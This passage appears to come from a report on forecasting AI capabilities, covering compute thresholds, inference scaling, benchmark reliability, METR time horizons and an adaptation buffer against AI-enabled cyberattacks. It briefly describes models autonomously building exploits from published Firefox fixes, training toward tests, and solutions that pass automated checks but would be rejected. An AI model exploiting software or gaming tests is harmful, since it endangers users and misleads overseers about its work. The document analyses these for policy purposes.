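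### Using the lag to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues against plans to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands indefinitely. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden. She proposes treating the lag before capabilities spread as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case for adapting society as well as restricting models.

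Her examples of preparation include helping power and water companies improve their security, building the best models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. To get more time, she suggests that developers delay open releases of models with new dangerous capabilities and that researchers forecast those capabilities earlier. The buffer begins when people can clearly see a capability coming, so it can be longer than the lag between the first model with that capability and later models that match it.

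Pilz and colleagues also want leading developers to use their better models for defence, but they warn that this can't always work. For instance, even a very good protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a real test of the idea. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to work on safety. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similarly strong at building complete attacks, so the defenders' head start was a little under five months. GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview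 on Epoch AI's index, so the head start may have been longer for the full capability.

After a vulnerability is found, users remain exposed until they install the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that the fixes can also help attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes changes to its code before it ships them to users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the published changes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each.

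In October 2026 so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment the risks started to materialise, but he also took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working. Both readings are possible, because a disclosure may mean a defender found the flaw before any attacker did. The five months helped, but they were not enough to finish the repairs.

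Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several such threats arrived within a few years, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control. Adapting to biological threats could also be harder than adapting to software threats. A company can ship a software update in days, but new vaccines and the factories to make them usually take years, so a five-month warning would help much less.

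## What does inference-time scaling do to forecasts based on training compute?

Developers can make a trained model more capable by letting it use more computing power on each task, which researchers call inference-time scaling. This extra computing power does not count as training compute, so forecasts based on training compute leave it out.

A single answer takes very little computing compared with training. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A 10,000-token answer from a model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, or one five-billionth of a 10^25 FLOP training run. A user could give one important question 10,000 times as much computing and still use only two millionths of the training compute.

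Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined the consequences for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) and more cautiously in a second version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025).

### How more computing improves an answer

The simplest method is to let a model reason for longer. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. On a difficult mathematics test, o1's accuracy kept rising as OpenAI multiplied the compute available for each answer.

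A model can also make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Kimi K3, for example, completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and 22 attempts have a 90% chance. Repeated attempts only help if somebody can tell which one succeeded. That is easy for a break-in or a mathematical proof that software can check, and much harder for a business plan.

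Models can also work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) describes an agent that researches a company by searching databases and news, starting a second agent to compare the company with its competitors, and combining the results. The text from each step becomes input to the next, so the amount of computing grows quickly. Koparkar cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Koparkar works for Nvidia, which sells the chips and benefits from high estimates of demand, but *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) also reports that long agent tasks now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services.

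### What each gain costs

OpenAI's o3 is an older but well-documented example of the usual curve. In December 2024 it scored 76% to 88% on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, depending on how much computing it used. OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, scored around 10% with about one ten-thousandth of the computing. The score therefore rose nearly 80 points over four tenfold increases in computing, an average of about 20 points for each. Some of the improvement came from better training, though. Within the o1 family, varying the amount of computing changed the score only from 25% to 32%.

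Repeated attempts produce a similar curve when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model solves a third of the tasks on a test once in ten attempts, another third once in a hundred, and the rest once in a thousand. Each time attempts rise tenfold, the model starts to solve roughly another third of the test.

Ord converts inference into training compute with a rule of thumb. Research from 2021 and 2023 suggested that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses a value in between, which amounts to

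equivalent training compute = training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

Ten times the inference is then worth about five times the training compute, or one year of growth on the 5-fold trend. Across the range, it is worth about nine to seventeen months of growth. If a dangerous capability needs 100 times today's training compute, the trend reaches that amount in 2.9 years. A developer using 100 times as much inference could reach the capability in about ten months.

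The rule is rough, since the research behind it predates o1 and the exchange rate depends on the task. Developers also can't repeat the gain indefinitely. Ord notes that performance often stops improving after a few tenfold increases, and that getting past the plateau takes substantial research. But even one increase of this size means that a forecast of when a model will have a capability also needs to state the cost per task, because one model may be able to do a task for $10,000 two years before another can do it for $100.

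### Extra computing after release

Where developers use the extra inference matters a lot for regulators. Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which helps a released model with users' tasks, from inference during training, which helps a developer make better models in the lab.

Extra inference at deployment weakens the connection between compute thresholds and capability. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, gets 10,000 times the usual inference and performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how much extra inference a smaller model would need to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP, at the low end, middle and high end of Ord's range.

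| Training compute | If 10× inference is worth 10× training | If worth 5× | If worth about 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100-fold | 720-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,000-fold | 19,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Performance probably plateaus before reaching the largest increases in the table. The smaller ones are realistic, at least for someone who needs a model to do only a few tasks. Lowering the thresholds to account for this would cover many more models, most of which nobody will ever run with that much inference compute.

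In February, Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of regulating by training compute. In the October version, he wrote only that it complicates the approach, and that regulators need not abandon thresholds. Large models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. This argument is weaker if models become dangerous at a fixed level of skill, because a small model with enough inference could also reach that level.

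Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. This would complicate the law, and because reasoning training is now common, the lower threshold might cover nearly every serious model. Regulators could instead test what models can do with plenty of inference compute. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

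The two versions also differ on open-weight models. Someone who downloads or steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. If inference makes up most of the total cost, the weights are worth less to a company that wants to serve millions of customers. In February, Ord concluded that open models would pose less danger of spreading capabilities. The October version qualifies this with "somewhat" and adds an exception for people who need only a few answers, for instance about how to obtain a biological weapon. They can afford heavy inference, so more models become good enough for them.

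Events in 2026 support the exception. GLM-5.3, an open model, built its attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, and Mantell and Stewart note that it did so without human input. A criminal needs only one working attack, so a high price per task is not much of an obstacle.

Inference at deployment shortens the arrival window, because someone can get a new capability early by paying a high price for each task. The diffusion window also begins earlier, but it may last longer if few people can afford that price at first. Its length depends on how fast prices fall. If they fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a capability that starts at 100 times the normal price reaches the normal price in 1.8 years. Ord thinks governments and safety researchers could use such a period to study powerful systems before those systems transform the economy.

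Heavy inference also limits how many copies of a new model can run at once. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. But there are now so many chips that this would still leave a lot of copies. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because agents can work around the clock, that would take only about 33 million to 170 million of them. If each agent needed 100 times as much computing, the chips could still run 330,000 to 1.7 million. These figures are upper limits because they assume that all the chips are installed and running agents.

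### Extra computing inside the lab

A developer can use the same methods to produce training data. It might let a reasoning model attempt thousands of programming problems, keep the solutions that pass the tests, and train the next model on them. Ord expects this mainly to revive pre-training, which may have slowed because developers ran short of good text.

Repeating the process could have a larger effect. A developer uses a lot of inference to amplify a model, trains a new model to give the same answers without the extra inference, and then amplifies the new model. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind used it for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

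AlphaGo Zero's network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program called the network thousands of times to look several moves ahead, which made it play better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle started again after 25,000 games. Within three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it reached a rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. With the search switched off, the network alone was rated 3,055, so it could now do with very little inference much of what had previously needed a lot.

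Language models may not improve in the same way, because many useful tasks, unlike Go, have no reliable test of success. In February, Ord wrote that the method might lead to "explosive growth" in capabilities. In the October version, he wrote "more rapid growth" instead and treated the lack of any visible success with the method on language models as a warning sign. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, and Ord saw little improvement from it.

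If the method does work, it could shorten the arrival window without outsiders knowing. This compute counts towards the EU's threshold, but on Ord's reading the Act requires oversight only when a developer puts the model on the European market. A company could therefore improve its internal models considerably before regulators or the public saw them. Developers do have unreleased models, three of which appear in Anthropic's loss chart.

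Distillation also removes the cost barrier that heavy inference creates at deployment, because it puts the capability in the model's weights. A leak or an open release would then spread the capability as quickly as before, so the diffusion window could close soon after release.

### GPT-5 and GPT-6

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a developer getting a better model from a smaller training run. Each whole-numbered GPT model had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifteenth as much.

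OpenAI had already built a bigger model, GPT-4.5, which may have begun as an attempt at GPT-5 and was released in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic and considered this a disaster. Pre-training still worked, but researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and GPT-4.5 did at least that well.

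Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the saving with round numbers. A developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

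According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, and get something better still, because it lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, computing and specially prepared tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. So it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. OpenAI's spending on research compute probably still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller final run doesn't mean that GPT-5 took less computing to develop overall.

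Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months. Tripling post-training compute would add only about 2% to total training compute at the start, but would double the total once the two were equal. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good data or suitable tasks prevented it.

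The prediction appears to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) reports that training it was the company's largest run yet, with pre-training on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the chips were Nvidia Grace Blackwells, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026).

There is no public FLOP figure for GPT-6, but the number of chips allows a rough estimate. A Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100. At 30% of full speed, 100,000 Blackwell chips would match Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in ten days and its estimate for Grok 4 in about two and a half months. GPT-6's training run may therefore be the largest known or somewhat smaller than Grok 4's, depending on how long it lasted.

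In 2025, a forecaster extrapolating from GPT-5 would have expected training runs to stay small, while one extrapolating from earlier GPT models would have expected far larger runs. Better post-training interrupted the growth of OpenAI's training compute for about a year and a half, after which growth resumed. Other developers may not have returned to larger runs, since Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

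### What a single compute total leaves out

When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so a single total was a reasonable guide to capability. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI described three reasons why the total has become a worse guide. Google DeepMind has an interest in how governments regulate models, but most of the article's examples come from other companies.

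The first problem is that two models trained with the same total compute can have very different abilities, because some kinds of training improve a model much more per FLOP than others. OpenAI probably based o1 on GPT-4o and added less than 10% to its compute. The extra training and longer reasoning raised the score on a test of PhD-level science from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised a model's score on a mathematics contest from 10% to 71% with reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

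A second problem is that most current rules don't count compute that goes into a model indirectly. A developer that distils a large model into a small one counts only the small model's training. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 5 × 10^24, the small one would fall below the EU's threshold even though much of its ability came from a training run far above it.

Reward models, separate models that score a trained model's answers during reinforcement learning, are another indirect use. Building one can require millions of sample answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but compute rules don't count the computing used to build them. Biden's executive order, unlike the AI Act, also left out the computing used to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, generating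 that data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

The third problem is that a model can become more capable after a regulator has classified it. Software such as Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to files, databases and other programs, which makes it a much better programmer without further training. Companies keep improving these tools, so a model's abilities can keep growing after its training ends.

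Regularly adjusting a threshold would be enough if developers were only getting more efficient at pre-training. Epoch AI doubts it is enough when the training process itself keeps changing, because nobody knows how much each kind of computing contributes or how the kinds interact. The same uncertainty affects forecasts, because F, the multiple of today's compute that a capability needs, has no single value if it depends on how a developer divides compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and distillation.

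Epoch AI still sees a role for compute, partly because the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to come from the developers that use the most compute. The article recommends combining compute figures with tests of capability, and considering rules for whole companies or particular applications. Company-wide rules would avoid some of the accounting problems because regulators wouldn't have to assign each computation to a particular model.

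### Counting chips as well as training runs

A company that runs millions of agents needs large data centres for inference, and outsiders can estimate its capacity from chip sales, satellite images and financial reports. A forecaster who counts chips in use as well as training runs can recover some of the information that training compute no longer provides. Epoch AI already estimates how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and inference combined.

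The number of chips understates how fast inference is growing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity measured in operations per second grew 2.6-fold. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the task's text so far from memory to write each token, and it often spends longer waiting for data than calculating. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore counts memory and the connections between chips as well as operations per second.

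Electricity use can be even more misleading. Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt on its new Vera Rubin systems as on the previous generation, according to Koparkar. This is a manufacturer's best case, but even a third of that gain would let a data centre increase its output tenfold by replacing its chips, without drawing more power.

More capacity can mean more tasks or more computing per task:

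inference capacity = number of tasks × computing per task

If the number of tasks stayed constant and all the 4.6-fold annual growth went into computing per task, Ord's rule would make it equivalent to a 2.9-fold annual increase in training compute. Combined with 5-fold annual growth in training compute, that would shorten the wait for a capability that needs 100 times today's compute from 2.9 years to 1.7, as long as there was no plateau. But the number of tasks is growing too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so the average task probably gets much less of the new computing than this calculation assumes.

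Inference is also harder to locate than training. Large training runs work best in one place, while a company can spread inference over many smaller sites. Ord expects this to weaken export controls, inspections of the largest data centres, and rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers. Leading developers also aren't the only ones with enough chips to scale up inference. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anyone with access to the rest could run an open model on it.

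Chip counts are therefore most useful for risks that depend on scale, such as how many AI workers a company could run at once or how quickly it could automate its own research. They are much less useful for a single dangerous task. One of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost $1,000, enough to rent one chip for a few hundred hours at a few dollars an hour, which is too little computing to notice in a national total.

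## Can benchmark scores show what extra compute buys?

A forecast of training or inference compute can support a date for legislation only if somebody can convert it into a forecast of what models will be able to do. Scaling laws predict only loss, while lawmakers want to know whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a toxin. Researchers usually try to estimate such abilities by looking at how scores rise with compute on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

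### Where compute predicts scores well

Compute predicts average scores well when the training method stays the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple and tested the models on twelve common benchmarks. After correcting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, they found that accuracy Q follows

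−log Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. Accuracy then rises in an S-shape, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on the worst benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems.

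OpenAI had similarly predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute.

These results show that a developer can predict its own next model fairly well, but predicting several years ahead from outside is harder. Krajewski and colleagues kept the network design, the mix of data and the ratio of text to parameters constant, and a 6.7-fold increase in compute is little more than a year of growth on the 5-fold trend. Their largest run used about one ten-thousandth of the compute of Grok 4's.

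Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to the outsider's problem in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for about 7,000 models that many developers trained in different ways, and asked what score a given amount of pre-training compute makes attainable. To exclude flukes, they estimated the score that 98% of models with similar compute stay below. They fitted a curve to the models from one period, then checked it against those released in the next few months.

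On four of the six benchmarks, the curve still fit new models, and the share that fell below it stayed within two points of 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, because the attainable score kept rising at the same compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters could score 3% on a set of hard competition problems at the start of their data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge more, the attainable score rose from 15% to 52%. Part of each increase comes from extra compute, because developers now train small models on much more text. But anyone who had forecast mathematical ability from the early models' compute would have predicted that it would arrive much later than it did.

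Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, show roughly how large such errors can be. In data mostly from 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI found that scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's o1 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o. At the rate Epoch AI found, that gain would take about 260 times as much training compute, but OpenAI probably used less than 10% more.

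### Single tasks and sudden rises

Scores on individual tasks are much less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

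A benchmark's average score can rise smoothly even if the score on every task jumps. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks, that each goes from impossible to easy at a certain amount of compute, and that these amounts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The average score then rises steadily, by 25 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster could predict the average almost perfectly and still have no idea which 25 tasks the next tenfold increase will make easy. This is a serious limitation for regulation, because a law about hacking or biological weapons depends on a few particular tasks.

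The scoring method also affects how predictable benchmark scores are. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examined multiple-choice tests question by question. The probability a model assigns to the right answer tends to rise with compute, but whether it picks that answer also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones, which are harder to predict.

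Forecasting from loss instead of compute helps somewhat. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities, even if their size and design differ, as long as they trained on the same data. This may not hold when the training data differ. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections and found that which collection looked better depended on the text used to measure loss. Even with the same collections and tasks, two research teams could get different trends. On a test of common sense, one team's scores rose smoothly while the other's went up and down.

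OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves in late 2026, but the companies train on different private data, so an outsider can't assume that the company with the lower loss has the more capable model.

### How scores mislead

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would be useful only while better models can still score noticeably higher. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A later model could score at most 2.4 points higher, even if it were far better at mathematics.

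Epoch AI finds that benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years, so a regulator who ties a legal duty to a benchmark score may need a new test soon after the law takes effect. Scores at the bottom of the scale are just as uninformative. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they misread the question format.

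Developers can also train towards a test, which probably inflated GLM-5.3's score on the hacking test CyberGym. It is harder to show that a model has seen the test questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in scores on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. They used each model's score on an older set of problems to predict its AIME score, then checked whether models released after the contest did better than predicted. They did slightly better, but with 90 models the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). Some inflation is possible, but it can't explain most of the progress on AIME.

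A more general bias comes from choosing tasks that a computer can mark. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and automatic tests check the results. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass. A fix can pass every test and still be badly written or break something the tests don't cover.

Reinforcement learning makes this bias worse because it also works best on tasks with checkable answers, so developers can improve a model most on the kind of work that benchmarks measure best. Regulators who rely on benchmarks may therefore expect AI to do most office work sooner than it will. But it is easy to check whether a break-in succeeded, so progress in hacking could be about as fast as the benchmarks suggest.

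### Combining tests into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get round saturation by placing easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. Its formula gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise above that as ability increases. Epoch AI finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known results. One version used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, provided other models' results connect the benchmarks they were run on.

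The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and the scale has no meaningful zero, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. Differences in score are easier to understand as test results. GPT-4, at about 126, solved 92% of a set of school mathematics problems but only 1% of a mock AIME exam. GPT-5, about 24 points higher, solved 87% of the mock exam and about a quarter of FrontierMath's easier tiers. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of five points was associated with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

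*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that ability had risen in a straight line over time. The calculation uses neither release dates nor compute, so it does not assume this trend. But the shape of the trend depends on the scale used to measure ability. On the curve that Epoch AI assumes, an improvement from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as one from 95% to 98%. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and stretch some parts of the scale more than others. The index is therefore better evidence of which model is ahead than of how much faster progress has become.

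A general index can also miss a dangerous specialised model. Epoch AI notes that such a model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A general index is therefore a poor trigger for rules about hacking or biology, although Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon measures AI models in a unit people can understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people with about five years' experience on average attempt each task, and METR works out a typical time from the successful attempts. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

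The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are and has little to do with how long the model spends on them. Models usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can also be more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

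A doubling means a model can handle tasks twice as long at the same success rate, so a rise from one hour to two counts the same as a rise from eight to 16. Real work is usually messier than METR's tasks. The people METR hires also don't know the project in advance, so two hours on its measure is closer to what a new freelancer does in two hours than to what an experienced employee does. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels.

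These problems affect the current horizon more than the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, notes that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on any constant factor. If the true horizon for ordinary work were only a tenth of the measured one, every milestone would come 3.3 doublings later, which is 23 months if horizons double every seven months and just under a year if they double every three and a half.

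But METR has been running out of hard tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. By February METR considered the enlarged set nearly saturated. When it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, it could say only that the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

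The top of that interval is more than six times the bottom, a gap of about 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every three and a half months, METR's uncertainty about a single model equals more than nine months of progress. Longer tasks would reduce that uncertainty, but someone has to pay experts to spend days or weeks on each one.

METR has also proposed a measure based on cost. People and an AI agent work on the same kind of open-ended problem, such as making a program faster, and METR plots how much each improves the result for a given budget. Agents tend to do better with small budgets and people with large ones. The budget at which people catch up is the agent's "expenditure horizon". This measure avoids pass-or-fail marking and includes the cost of inference, which time horizons don't fully account for.

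METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimated that each 1% improvement takes roughly $2,500 of human labour. The expenditure horizons of the models it tested ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The method overstates an agent's ability if the developer trained the agent on the problem, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains on this one.

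### Epoch's test for a speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures to test whether progress had sped up. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the mock AIME exam. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

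For each measure Epoch AI compared eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line that could bend once, at a date the software chose
- a line that steepens very gradually
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a rigid one, so a close fit is little evidence that a curve is right. Epoch AI therefore compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, for instance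 by using only record-setting models or only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and checked whether leaving out a few data points changed which curve did best.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The pair of separate lines predicted best across them. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. But several of the curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the test can't distinguish a single change of pace from an ongoing acceleration. The two possibilities would lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

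WeirdML scores showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted them best. One possible reason is that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks that allow few attempts and no tools. Another is that Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

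In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the ECI result. The best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. If five points still equal one doubling of time horizons, the doubling time should have fallen from ten months to about four. METR's own data show a similar change. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, puts the growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

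The cause is less certain than the speed-up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. With so few record-setting models, the estimated date could easily be wrong by that much. Epoch AI also notes that developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the data can't separate their effects.

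### What training compute did over the same years

Training compute shows no matching speed-up. On Epoch AI's trend it grew 5-fold a year throughout, and the largest publicly known runs stopped growing after July 2025. The number of ECI points that developers got from each tenfold increase in compute therefore changed:

| Models | ECI points per year | Points per tenfold increase, if compute grew 5-fold a year |
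|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | about 9 |
| Reasoning, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | 20 |

If training runs actually grew more slowly than 5-fold in the second period, the last figure should be higher than 20.

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have put the compute needed for that gain at about 600 times GPT-4's, or more than 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a third of GPT-4's compute.

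Developers' total compute was still growing, so the extra points did come with extra compute. But a forecaster who knows only the size of training runs can't assume that an ECI point, or a doubling of the time horizon, always takes the same number of FLOP.

### From a hacking score to real attacks

The last step is to relate scores to actual harm. Hacking is a good domain for examining this, because by late 2026 there was evidence from outside the laboratory as well as from tests.

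The tests had correctly shown that models could hack. The defenders' discoveries with Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face confirmed that they can do so outside artificial exercises.

The amount of harm is much harder to work out from a score. A simulated network without defenders, like AISI's, can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A test can also understate the danger, because it offers a fixed set of targets, while a criminal can try thousands of companies until they find one with a badly maintained system.

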